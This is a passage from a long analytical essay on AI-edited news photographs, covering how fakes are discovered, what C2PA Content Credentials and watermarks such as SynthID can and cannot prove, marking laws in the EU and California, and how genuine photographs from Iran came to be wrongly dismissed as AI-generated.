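| Hajj, 2006 | Visible flaw | About a day | 920 pictures withdrawn |
| Iranian missiles, 2008 | Visible flaw and comparison | Within a day | Picture withdrawn |
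| Contreras, 2014 | Confession | Almost four months | End of contract, archive removed |
| Princess of Wales, 2024 | Visible flaw | Hours | Picture withdrawn, apology |
| SalamPix, 2026 | Doubts about the supplier | Up to about two months for the January picture | Roughly 1,000 pictures removed by ANP |
| Trump–Xi, 2026 | Comparison and visible flaws | Hours | No White House comment by the next day |

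Seamless editing most hinders discoveries that depend on someone spotting a visible flaw. Preference training penalizes many of the flaws that exposed these pictures, such as badly blended edges and deformed hands. However, the experiments on ordinary viewers understate how well this method has worked, because a famous picture has a huge audience and only one person has to notice a flaw.

Suppose each viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing a flaw and reporting it, independently of the others. If 100,000 people see the picture, somebody will almost certainly report it. If only 500 people see it in an agency's archive, the chance of a report is about 5%. This may partly explain why the flaws in a front-page picture were reported within a day, while those in SalamPix's pictures went unreported for weeks. Now suppose better editing software makes flaws so hard to see that each viewer's chance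 falls to 1 in 10 million. Even with 100,000 viewers, the chance of a report is then only about 1%.

Large audiences also raise false alarms, such as those about a third arm in the Trump–Xi picture and AI manipulation of a Tehran crowd photograph. The New York Times stood by the Tehran photograph, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*.

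Comparing a suspect image with another picture is much more reliable. However natural Trump's new expression looked, the edited image could still be compared with the photographs that AFP and Reuters had already distributed. An edit that preserves the whole background makes comparison easier in one way, because investigators can tell exactly which source photograph to look for. For example, the Tehran Times published what it said was a satellite image of a destroyed US radar installation in Qatar. According to The Decoder, the analyst Tal Hagin exposed it as an AI-altered Google Earth image.

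Investigators have no second picture to compare with a fake if the forger started from an unpublished photograph or generated the whole scene. They can still ask why nobody else photographed the same event. The absence of other pictures is much stronger evidence of forgery at an airport full of press photographers than in a country that restricts them.

Forensic software can detect even a seamless edit if it recognizes the hidden trace the editor leaves. In all seven cases, however, people suspected something before forensic tests provided any evidence. ANP tested SalamPix's pictures after Belga's tip, and Neuramancer tested five that were already in doubt. Detectors are best suited to checking a few suspicious pictures, but when they are used this way, a forged picture that arouses no suspicion may never be tested.

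Doubting the supplier is the most promising defence against seamless edits, because it gives an agency reason to reject pictures in which nobody can find a fault. Suppose that 95% of an agency's suppliers are careful and 0.1% of their pictures are fake, while the other 5% are careless and 30% of their pictures are fake. If a randomly chosen picture from a supplier turns out to be fake, the chance that the supplier is careless rises from 5% to 94%, and the chance that its next picture is fake rises from about 1.6% to about 28%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an agency might reasonably remove a thousand photographs after proving that a handful were false.

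Distrusting that supplier also means doubting its genuine pictures, which would still be 72% of the total. Some of the SalamPix photographs may be real records of protests that few other people photographed, but they have now lost nearly all their value as evidence. The same would be true of the picture of the schoolgirls if its only support were SalamPix's name.

Relying on doubts about suppliers is also difficult because those doubts may themselves depend on visible flaws in the pictures. The published accounts do not establish what made Belga doubt SalamPix. If a Belga employee saw a malformed hand, the discovery began with a visible flaw, and more seamless pictures might still be on sale. If Belga doubted SalamPix because of its contacts or its access to Iranian sites, better editing would have made no difference.

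A photographer can confess to an edit however good it is, but nobody can rely on that happening. The Iranian photographer confessed after the pictures came under investigation, while Contreras volunteered his confession. Penalties as severe as AP's discourage cheating, but probably confessions too.

### Cases that nobody has discovered

All these examples are manipulated photographs that somebody discovered, so they are a biased sample. The number of known cases depends on both how many people cheat and how often they get caught, so it cannot be used alone to estimate how many fakes exist. For example, ten fakes with a 70% chance of discovery would produce seven known cases on average, and so would 700 fakes with a 1% chance.

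The same bias affects discovery times. Most of the famous fakes were discovered in less than two days, but a fake that has gone undetected for ten years is not in the table. Known cases also make visible flaws look more common than they are, since flawed edits are the easiest to catch. If preference training made edits harder to notice, the number of known cases could fall while the number of fakes rose.

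Kaptur says that the agencies' supply chain has always let in some manipulated images but that they were "almost always" caught there, and that the system works for about 99.9% of images. Nobody can confirm either claim from discovered cases, because these leave out any manipulated images that were never found. The SalamPix affair gives a reason for doubt. If DW is right that the Mahabad picture is AI-generated, and if it entered the archives around the time of the protest, it went unexposed for more than three years. DW examined it because of newer pictures from the same supplier.

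Surveys also miss mistakes that outlets never discovered. Kaptur cites a 2026 study by Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor in Hannover who used to run a photo agency. It surveyed 534 people across the industry and found that 23.6% of media outlets had published AI-generated content unintentionally, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The rise could mean that more fakes got through, that newsrooms became better at finding them, or both.

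Checking pictures that nobody suspects would give a better estimate. An agency could pick published photographs at random each month, ask for the original files and report how many had forbidden changes. AP made a similar comparison of nearly 500 pictures with their originals, but all were by one photographer, Contreras. World Press Photo checks files from many photographers, but its 2015 disqualifications cannot be used to estimate the rate in daily news, because the contest has strict rules on toning and gives photographers a strong incentive to improve their pictures.

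Whether premise 4 is true, that newsroom rules do not make up for what viewers and detectors miss, therefore depends on how a photograph reached the newsroom. It is false where an agency can demand the original from a photographer whose career depends on the answer, and sometimes does so without already being suspicious. It is mostly true of handouts and of pictures from partners whose work nobody has checked since they joined the network, unless other cameras recorded the same event. Kill notices limit the damage, but someone who believed in the gunman in January may never have seen the correction in March.

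## What Content Credentials and watermarks can prove

Premise 5 is that provenance does not make up for what viewers, detectors and newsroom rules miss. The SalamPix pictures reached magazines because of a supplier's reputation, and editors later in the supply chain had little else to judge them by. Content Credentials are meant to put a signed record inside the file, so that an editor or a reader can check part of a picture's history without trusting every company that handled it. Watermarks can identify some AI-made pictures that lack such a record.

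Neither Content Credentials nor watermarks depend on how an edit looks. An AI editor trained to make seamless changes is no better at forging a signature than one that makes obvious changes, so preference training does not directly weaken provenance. Premise 5 depends on whether records and watermarks are reliable and whether they reach the person looking at the picture.

### How a record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, writes the specification for Content Credentials. A Content Credentials record starts with assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as which camera took it, when, and any edits. Under the specification, the camera or editing program gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it.

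One assertion in the record holds a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the bytes of the file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash. If a forger moves the record from a genuine photograph to a fake, the hash in the record will not match the hash of the fake.

The signature prevents the forger from replacing the hash in the record with one calculated from the fake. The camera calculates the signature from the claim using a private key, a secret number that it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but changing the hash or any other assertion requires a new signature, which the forger can't make without the private key.

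A certificate connects the public key to its owner, such as a Nikon camera, and a certificate authority vouches for that connection. C2PA (2025) adopted X.509, the certificate standard that secure websites also use. But anybody can make a certificate with an impressive name on it, so C2PA keeps a list of trusted signers. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) therefore uses "valid" for a record that is intact and "trusted" for an intact record whose signer is also on the list. A forger who signs a fake as "City News Agency" with a homemade certificate gets a record that is valid but not trusted.

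Editing a picture changes its bytes, so the original hash no longer matches. Software that supports the standard writes a new record that lists the changes and keeps the earlier record inside it, then signs the result with its own key. Someone checking the final picture can follow the records back to the camera if every program along the way added its own.

The checking software, called a validator, recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and checks whether the signer is on the trust list. It can also check whether the certificate authority has revoked the certificate.

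### From the camera to the reader

Suppose an agency photographer uses a camera that signs its files to take the picture of the mayor accepting an envelope. When Nikon added this feature to its Z6III in 2025, photographers requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. The agency's photo desk can verify that a camera with such a certificate signed this exact file, but it can't tell from the signature alone whether the photographer pointed the camera at a garage or at a screen showing an AI image of one. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a signing service for still photographs, addresses this by testing whether the subject was three-dimensional.

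The desk then crops the picture and brightens it. If its software supports the standard, the new record lists both changes and includes the camera's record. Such a history cannot prove that nobody made misleading edits, although Nikon's announcement suggested it could. A crop that cuts a second person out of the handover goes into the record as an ordinary crop. An editor can open the original to see what the crop removed, but a reader normally has only the finished picture.

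Next, the newspaper's website makes smaller copies for phones. Any recompression or change of format breaks the hash even if the picture looks the same, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. If the website signs each copy as a further edit, readers can verify the newspaper's signature and the earlier records. Otherwise, they get a broken record or none, and still have to rely on the newspaper's name.

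Finally, a reader shares the picture on a social platform. Goedecke, a software engineer, says that sending a picture as a Facebook message and downloading it again removes the record. Records add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, so a large platform has a financial reason to discard them. A screenshot also lacks the record. Someone who receives the mayor's photograph in either of these ways cannot verify it, although the agency could that morning.

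Goedecke's example covers one route through one platform, so it does not show how platforms in general treat records. C2PA names LinkedIn and YouTube as platforms that display Content Credentials. But displaying a label does not mean the platform preserves the record in the file, and a viewer who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere needs that record.

C2PA's remedy for stripping is to store a copy of the record on a server and use a watermark or fingerprint in the picture to find it. A watermark can carry an identifier that survives a screenshot. A fingerprint is a number calculated from the picture's pixels that, unlike a cryptographic hash, changes little when someone resizes the image. Software can compare it with stored fingerprints, but two different pictures can occasionally match. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026)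 judge that a watermark linked to a securely signed record can support high-confidence results, while fingerprints are useful mainly for investigators who check each match by hand.

### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed assertions about a file, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. A trusted record is a valid one whose signer C2PA also recognizes. Young and colleagues at Microsoft stress that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true", although Microsoft helped found C2PA and has no obvious reason to understate what the records can do.

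A photograph with a flawless record can still mislead. An enemy of the mayor could hire a lookalike and photograph a staged handover, or the mayor could really take an envelope that contained a birthday card and the caption could call it a bribe. A signer can include a caption in the record, but the signature proves only who wrote it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of ways to establish where pictures come from, adds that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. For example, an editor could alter a picture in ordinary software and then sign the finished version as if it were new.

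Knowing the signer can still be useful. If the Revolutionary Guards' platform had signed its pictures honestly, SalamPix's customers could have learned where some of the pictures came from, though not whether the scenes were real. But the supplier could have removed the signature, so customers would have been protected only if they had refused unsigned pictures.

The signature covers only the protected parts of a file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the specification, found that some of the information people most want to check can change without breaking the signature. The specification lets a camera leave certain bytes out of the hash, partly so that a photographer can delete a location later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores its GPS coordinates in these excluded bytes. When the researchers inserted a false location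 into a Pixel picture, a C2PA-certified validator accepted the file and displayed it.

A forger could also replace the time while leaving the pixels as the camera signed them. A camera or program can have an outside service timestamp its signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to that timestamp, so a forger can remove it and attach another. If the mayor says he was in another city on the evening in question, the dispute is about time and place, where the record is weakest.

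Provenance records can also stop validating over time. A picture from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Krawetz is a prominent critic of C2PA, but the group's examples are concrete and others can reproduce them. Some of the problems have known solutions. Google adopted a few of the group's suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

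### The Nikon Z6III

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that let the Z6III camera sign pictures, and on September 4 it confirmed a flaw involving the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how the Z6III would sign the combined picture even if it included a shot from a camera without a certificate.

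PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the flaw, soon afterward used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an airplane. He converted it to Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a file from a second Z6III that had no certificate. He then used the multiple-exposure mode on his certified camera, which signed an exact digital copy of the image.

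The cryptography worked as designed. The hash matched the file, and the key and certificate were genuine. But the claim that the camera had captured the scene was false, and no signature can verify such a claim. A valid signature shows only that the camera signed the picture, so its value depends on how hard it is to get the camera to sign a picture it didn't capture.

A system of this kind needs a way to withdraw trust once someone finds a flaw, and the Z6III exposed a problem with doing so that went beyond Nikon. The company suspended the service and announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. But a camera that already held a certificate could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* also reports that the available validators did not check for revocation by default. When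 Horshack forced a validator to check, his images failed, as they should have.

Golaszewski and colleagues trace the missing revocation check to the specification, which makes it optional out of concern for privacy. The specification only allows a validator to check a certificate by querying a server, which can reveal to the server's operator whose pictures someone is examining. The researchers argue that downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would be more private, because the operator would not learn which certificate the user was checking, but the specification forbids such lists.

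The certificate for Horshack's camera was reportedly revoked in November 2025. In a 2026 test of an AI image the camera had signed, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. C2PA had certified both validators, but neither mentioned the revocation, so an editor who used only Adobe's would have had no warning.

Revocation also harms honest photographers. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on pictures they had already taken could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Anyone who had used the new feature to photograph a real event lost that proof along with Horshack. Similarly, the genuine photographs in SalamPix's archive lost their value when agencies stopped trusting the supplier. In August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled a year later.

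Nikon's feature was technically in beta, and Horshack, who was demonstrating the flaw rather than trying to deceive anyone, thought the company had responded as quickly and fully as it could. But Young and colleagues believe the problem is not limited to Nikon. They conclude that a conventional camera without an internet connection cannot support high-confidence results, because its owner has unlimited time and physical access to tamper with it. They recommend secure enclaves, isolated parts of a chip that protect keys from the rest of the device. Since version 2.3, C2PA's certificates can also indicate how secure a device is, so validators could in future show a lower-confidence result for a less secure camera.

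A few successful forgeries matter more while signatures are rare. Suppose fakes are easy to make and cameras sign 1% of genuine photographs. If one forger in 10,000 can obtain a camera signature, a signed picture of the mayor has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and an observer who first thought the handover 10% likely should become about 99% confident. If one forger in 1,000 can do it, the observer should be 92% confident. If one in 100 can, forgers sign as large a share of their pictures as honest photographers do, and the observer should be 53% confident, the same as with no record. These numbers are invented, but they show why revocation has to work quickly.

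### Adoption and the meaning of a missing record

The standard is spreading, by the measures its supporters use. C2PA launched a program on June 4, 2025, to certify products that make or check records. By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. On July 28, C2PA announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee, which Sony co-chairs. Leica and Canon sell cameras that can sign pictures. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, reports that the initiative has more than 6,000 members and says the Pixel 10 is bringing provenance to millions of people.

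C2PA presents certification as an independent sign that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the program relies largely on companies' own reports, without examining how their products work or reading their source code. The two certified validators gave conflicting results for Horshack's image, which supports the researchers' view.

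The number of companies also reveals little about how often readers see signed pictures. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* provides a more direct measure. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, regularly collects images from websites, most of them news sites, and checks them for Content Credentials. In its July 2026 results, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had them, and four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva, a design company, two. No camera maker or news agency had signed any.

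One of the 15 records no longer matched its picture, which IPTC says typically happens when a website's delivery network recompresses an image. Another had an expired certificate. The survey cannshow how many of the pictures without a record had one when they left the camera and lost it before publication. Readers can't use Content Credentials to check these pictures, whether they lost their record or never had one.

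As long as so few pictures are signed, a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. If 0.22% of genuine photographs had a record and no fakes did, learning that the mayor's photograph lacked one would lower an observer's confidence that it was genuine from 52.63% to 52.58%. C2PA advises people to treat content with missing or invalid records cautiously. In IPTC's sample, that advice would apply to more than 99% of the images, including nearly all the genuine photographs.

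If signing became normal, so that 90% of genuine photographs reached readers with a record and forgers could not get one, a missing record would reduce a picture's likelihood ratio from 10 down to 1. The observer would be back at 10%, as if the photograph did not exist. This would protect well against forgers, but it would also discredit a garage attendant who photographed a real bribe with an old phone. Young and colleagues accept that some authentic pictures will always lack secure records and call for research on how to keep people from dismissing them.

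Which pictures a device signs also matters. If a phone signed only the pictures edited with its AI tools, the records would help people recognize those edits, but unedited photographs would have no record. A picture from that phone without a record could then be genuine, or a platform could have stripped the record, or someone could have edited the picture in another program. OpenAI's position in IPTC's survey suggests a similar imbalance, in which records label some AI images but seldom help verify real photographs.

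### Privacy

A garage attendant might have good reason not to sign the photograph. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, objects that some supporters want records to permanently attach creators' identities to their work, although many people who make pictures do not want to be identified. C2PA's specification allows users to remove some sensitive information and asks companies to make participation optional, but the Forum warns that a company's product could override both protections. C2PA itself recognizes threats to privacy and civil liberties in its study of possible harms, according to the Forum's full report.

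A record can help identify a photographer even if it doesn't include a name. If each camera has its own certificate, anyone who finds the same certificate on two pictures can infer that the same camera took both. Someone could then trace an anonymous photograph of police violence to its photographer through a holiday picture signed with the same certificate. A recorded location and time can be just as dangerous for someone photographing protesters in Iran.

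Removing this information makes the record less useful, and two of the weaknesses that Golaszewski and colleagues found arose from attempts to protect privacy. The location is left out of the hash so that a photographer can delete it, but this also lets a forger replace it. The revocation check is optional so that users can keep what they are examining private, but a user who skips the check won't see a revocation. The researchers think better designs could avoid both trade-offs. For example, additional signatures could let someone delete a location without letting anyone substitute a false one. Even a better design, though, couldn't tell readers who took a picture while keeping the photographer anonymous.

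### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a set of tiny changes to a picture's pixels. An encoder adds them when the AI model produces the picture, and a decoder looks for the same pattern later. Because the pattern is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot that would remove a signed record. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that Google's SynthID watermark was still detectable in a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had screenshotted the image and shared it across several platforms.

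A watermark is added deliberately, so a decoder can check for a known signal, while forensic detectors rely on traces across the whole image that may be unfamiliar if the editor is new to them. In late 2026, pictures spread online that seemed to show President Trump kissing an aide on a golf course. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, reports that ZeroGPT, a popular online detector, rated one picture "93% real" and that another detector also classified it as real. A SynthID check found an invisible watermark showing that the picture was made with OpenAI's tools.

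The check worked because OpenAI had begun adding SynthID watermarks to its pictures in May 2026. A watermark can identify only pictures from companies that choose to add one, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out. The fact-checking organization Lead Stories (2026) therefore treats a watermark as very strong evidence of AI use but its absence as inconclusive.

Suppose half of all forgers use editors that add watermarks, and the watermarks always survive. If a check of the mayor's photograph finds none, the chance of a false picture falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and an observer's confidence rises from 53% to 69%. Once forgers learn to avoid those editors, a missing watermark is no longer evidence that the picture is real, and confidence returns to 53%. Watermarks therefore work best for detecting edits by people who are careless or do not mean to deceive.

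President Trump's October 2026 post about restoration work at the White House, which included before-and-after pictures of a column, may be an example of carelessness. gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026) reports that Google's detection tool flagged the "after" picture as "made or edited with OpenAI". Reddit users had noticed that the restored column had a different number of steps on each side, and that neither side matched the "before" picture. The camera angle and fine details of the two pictures were also suspiciously similar.

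Like the FLUX.2 traces in the SalamPix explosion picture, Google's label does not show whether someone invented the scene or only sharpened a real photograph of it. The uneven steps suggest that the model redrew part of the building, but they do not show whether workers restored the column. A visitor could check that by photographing it. The visible flaw and the hidden signal support each other in this case, but a more seamless edit would have left only the signal.

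It is also unclear what Google's tool detected. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that the Gemini app looks for both SynthID watermarks and Content Credentials, and OpenAI adds both to its pictures. In July, Lead Stories noted that Gemini recognized SynthID only in content from Google's own tools, so anyone checking a ChatGPT picture had to use OpenAI's website. By October, Google may have extended its tool to OpenAI's watermarks, or the tool may have read the file's Content Credentials.

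Asking a chatbot to check a picture adds another source of error, because the chatbot may misreport the result. Lead Stories found that Gemini mixed up different pictures' results in a single conversation. In January 2026, The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* reported that Google's tool gave conflicting answers about whether Google's AI had altered the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong crying.

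A forger can also attack the watermark itself. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and research in which diffusion-based image editing destroyed watermarks designed to survive ordinary handling. An editor that regenerates the whole picture could therefore erase another company's watermark as a side effect. A public decoder makes deliberate removal easier, because a forger can keep altering a picture until the decoder no longer detects the watermark. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before making a decoder public. Google launched a public website for SynthID in October 2026.

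Forgers can also use watermarks to discredit genuine pictures, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. One of the mayor's allies could ask an AI editor to brighten the real photograph slightly, then circulate the copy. A watermark check would correctly show that the copy was made or edited with AI, and many people would conclude that the handover never happened. Young and colleagues recommend that tools show which part of a picture was edited. Comparing the copy with the signed original would also expose the trick, if the original still had its record.

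An image's record and its watermark can contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions* points out that an image can have a cryptographically valid record that is misleading about its origin while its pixels contain an AI watermark. A reader who checks only one of the two would miss the conflict. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats such a conflict as useful because it gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

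### Marking laws

Governments can require marking where voluntary marking leaves gaps. Young and colleagues describe the European and Californian rules as of January 2026. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act was due to require companies offering generative AI to mark synthetic or manipulated images in a form that software can read, as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The EU was still preparing a code of practice on how to comply.

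California's AI Transparency Act applies to more of a picture's journey. Legislators were still amending it in January 2026, when its timetable was as follows:

| Start date | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Companies offering generative AI | Add a hidden mark to AI-made or AI-altered content, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Look for provenance data, preserve it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
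| January 2027 | Sites that host AI models | Do not knowingly offer models that leave out the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Give users the option of adding provenance data |

The duty on platforms would weaken premise 5 the most, since platforms can strip even a perfect record. The duty on camera makers would gradually make genuine photographs with records more common, but it covers only devices made for sale in California from 2028, and the devices' owners could leave the feature off.

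Young and colleagues doubt that companies can meet every requirement of California's law. It requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but beginners can remove visible marks and experts can remove hidden ones. The law also requires platforms to show provenance data in any widely adopted format. That could include ordinary unsigned photo metadata, which anyone can edit, so a platform might show a forged date alongside a secure one. Forgers could also practice against the public detection tools that the law requires.

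Laws that require AI images to be marked won't stop a forger who already has a copy of an open model that adds no mark. They should make casual edits made with popular tools easier to detect, such as the enhanced pictures of the pilot in Kuwait, where SynthID had already helped fact-checkers.

Premise 5 is false for a picture that arrives with an intact record from a secure camera and a signer the viewer has reason to trust, but in late 2026 it is true for almost every other picture online. Editors at agencies are the most likely to receive intact records, though they can often ask the photographer for the original anyway. A stranger who sees the mayor's photograph on a phone needs the record more but is much less likely to have it.

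## Doubt about genuine photographs, in public and in court

If all five premises were true, altered photographs would get past every check. People could then believe altered photographs or disbelieve genuine ones. The premises explain only the first mistake. For people to disbelieve genuine photographs, they must also suspect that fakes are getting through, and their suspicion may be much stronger than the facts justify.

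Before seeing the photograph of the mayor taking an envelope, an observer is 10% confident that the handover happened. If the photograph comes from an anonymous account and fakes are easy to make, that confidence should rise to 53%. An observer who still assumes that fakes are rare will be 98% confident, and badly misled if the picture is false. If an agency's staff photographer took the picture, 98% is the right figure. An observer who treats it like any anonymous picture will stop at 53%, and one who thinks such a picture is equally likely to exist whether or not the handover happened will stay at 10%.

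Disbelief can therefore spread without any new fakes. Rejecting genuine photographs may also be a more common mistake than accepting altered ones, because most photographs are genuine. If 10 in 1,000 pictures were altered and viewers judged them as accurately as participants in Nebioglu and colleagues' experiment judged inpainted pictures with original backgrounds, they would accept about 4 altered pictures and reject about 281 genuine ones. Those participants were looking for edits, and ordinary readers are probably less suspicious.

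### Believing altered photographs, and remembering them

The SalamPix affair showed that even professional picture editors can believe false photographs. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) found in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* that people were more easily misled when a realistic AI image seemed to provide strong evidence for a headline. They expect the problem to grow as generated images become more realistic.

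An altered photograph can also change what people remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) had 200 Americans look at 24 photographs for two minutes and then play Pac-Man for two minutes. Four groups of about 50 then each saw a different second set. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw them with 12 altered using Photoshop's AI tools, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw short AI-generated videos made from the original or the altered pictures. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs.

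People who saw the original photographs twice gave an average of 2.3 wrong answers about the 12 pictures that the researchers had altered for other groups. Those who saw the altered photographs gave 3.8, and those who saw videos of the altered photographs gave 4.6. Labeling the second set as AI-enhanced did not prevent the effect.

The study received new press coverage in October 2026, when Yildirim (2026) wrote in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* that people who saw altered images were also overly confident in their false memories. The paper supports this more clearly for video than for photographs. On a seven-point scale, average confidence in false memories was 4.5 for people who saw the originals twice, 5.0 for those who saw altered photographs and 5.4 for those who saw videos of altered photographs. Only the videos produced a statistically significant increase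 over the originals.

The experiment also differs considerably from real life. Participants had looked at two similar sets of pictures within minutes, so some may have confused one set with the other, and none had been present at the events. Altered objects, the category closest to an added envelope, had the smallest effect in still pictures, raising the rate of false memories from 16% to 21%. Altered people raised it from 19% to 42%.

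In an older experiment that did concern people's own lives, from 2002, psychologists showed 20 people a doctored childhood photograph of themselves in a hot-air balloon and asked them to imagine the ride. Half came to remember at least part of a ride that never happened. Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026) reports that the picture accounted for less than a third of the false memories, so imagining the ride probably caused much of the effect. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes a study in which words also distorted memory. Misleading AI summaries of a video cut the accuracy of people's memories from 84% to 45%.

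### Genuine photographs called fake

On March 1, 2026, Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran for a state-affiliated Iranian news service. The Guardian, The Telegraph and other outlets published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted colored "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and said the pictures were "very likely all AI-generated images."

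Forensic software often marks suspicious parts of a picture with heatmaps. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) asked two specialists about these particular heatmaps. Nikos Sarris, a senior researcher at the verification group MeVer, said they marked no meaningful flaw. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces where content comes from, believed the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated and pointed out that their legend read "Low / High / Map".

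Kouchari posted the original and edited versions of his pictures side by side. Both showed the same three people in the same positions, but the originals had flat, natural light and the published versions were heavily processed. He wrote that even posting the raw photographs would not persuade his accusers, and later deleted the post. Hamid Vakili provided stronger support, having photographed other victims at the same place seconds later from a different position.

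Vakili's pictures are good evidence mainly because a second photographer took them. As Wu and colleagues point out, current generators can keep the same faces and objects consistent across several invented scenes, so two matching pictures corroborate each other only if they come from separate sources. But Kouchari and Vakili supplied the same wire service, so they were not fully independent. The service's pictures also went out through Abaca, the French agency that had passed on SalamPix's material. A cautious reader had some reason to doubt the supply chain, but the heatmaps gave no further reason for doubt.

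A fabricated heatmap can persuade people because they trust real detectors. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that Kouchari's photographs are genuine. If the reader believes the heatmap came from a detector that is 15 times as likely to flag an altered picture as a genuine one, that confidence should fall to about 38%. But a heatmap can be invented for any picture, genuine or altered, so an invented one should leave the reader's confidence at 90%.

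On March 9, The New York Times published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of a crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square celebrating Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute used real forensic tools badly and called the picture a fabrication. TheWrap reports that the account cited uniform noise across the crowd and suspiciously regular spacing of the flags, among other reasons.

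One of the institute's tools was error level analysis, which saves a picture again as a JPEG and maps how much each part changes. A region pasted in from another file may change by a different amount. But Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, found that the institute had run at least some of its tests on a screenshot of an Instagram post, with parts of the app's interface still visible. Uploading the picture to Instagram and taking the screenshot had each reprocessed it, so the results revealed almost nothing about the original file.

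The Times said the analysis misrepresented ordinary image compression. It also named the photographer, gave the date and stated that it does not use AI to generate or manipulate images of real events. This defense relies on readers trusting the newspaper, as the testimonial account of photographs would predict. The institute later deleted its claims of fabrication, but by then its first post had been viewed more than 600,000 times.

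Some of these accusations have a basis. Deccan Herald's *Did Iran use AI on 'unseen' Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei's photo?* quotes a post reporting that Google's SynthID check had found a watermark in a widely published portrait of Khamenei. Other people could repeat that check on the same picture.

Some critics dismiss genuine photographs without offering any test. After a US strike killed more than a hundred girls at a school in Minab, Iran, false and AI-generated images circulated alongside authentic ones of the victims. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), Alimardani says that opposition media and accounts run by Iranians abroad dismissed verified pictures as AI-generated or recycled, with comments such as "the lighting is too good". Investigators later confirmed that the pictures were authentic.

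Comments like that suggest one way preference training could make people doubt genuine photographs. If people learn to associate polished light and color with AI, they may reject a real photograph that happens to look polished, or one that the photographer has processed heavily, as Kouchari had. Roca and colleagues suspected something similar when players of their quiz mistook real pictures with unusual light for AI images. Nobody has tested whether preference training causes this, and seamless edits to ordinary-looking photographs would not teach people to associate polish with AI.

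Propagandists can exploit both belief in fake images and doubt about genuine ones. ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026) describes an Iranian campaign that used AI to invent fires on a US aircraft carrier while dismissing authentic broadcasts as AI fakes. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes had not changed his team's investigations but had slowed them down. Investigators who preserve pictures for possible trials must now also show that the pictures are not AI-generated or manipulated.

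It is sometimes reasonable to hesitate before accepting a photograph as real. When President Trump posted a picture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, journalists were unsure whether it was real, and Poynter reported that The New York Times found AI detection tools of little help. Waiting for better evidence is different from rejecting a genuine photograph, though readers may see fakes in the meantime.

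### The liar's dividend

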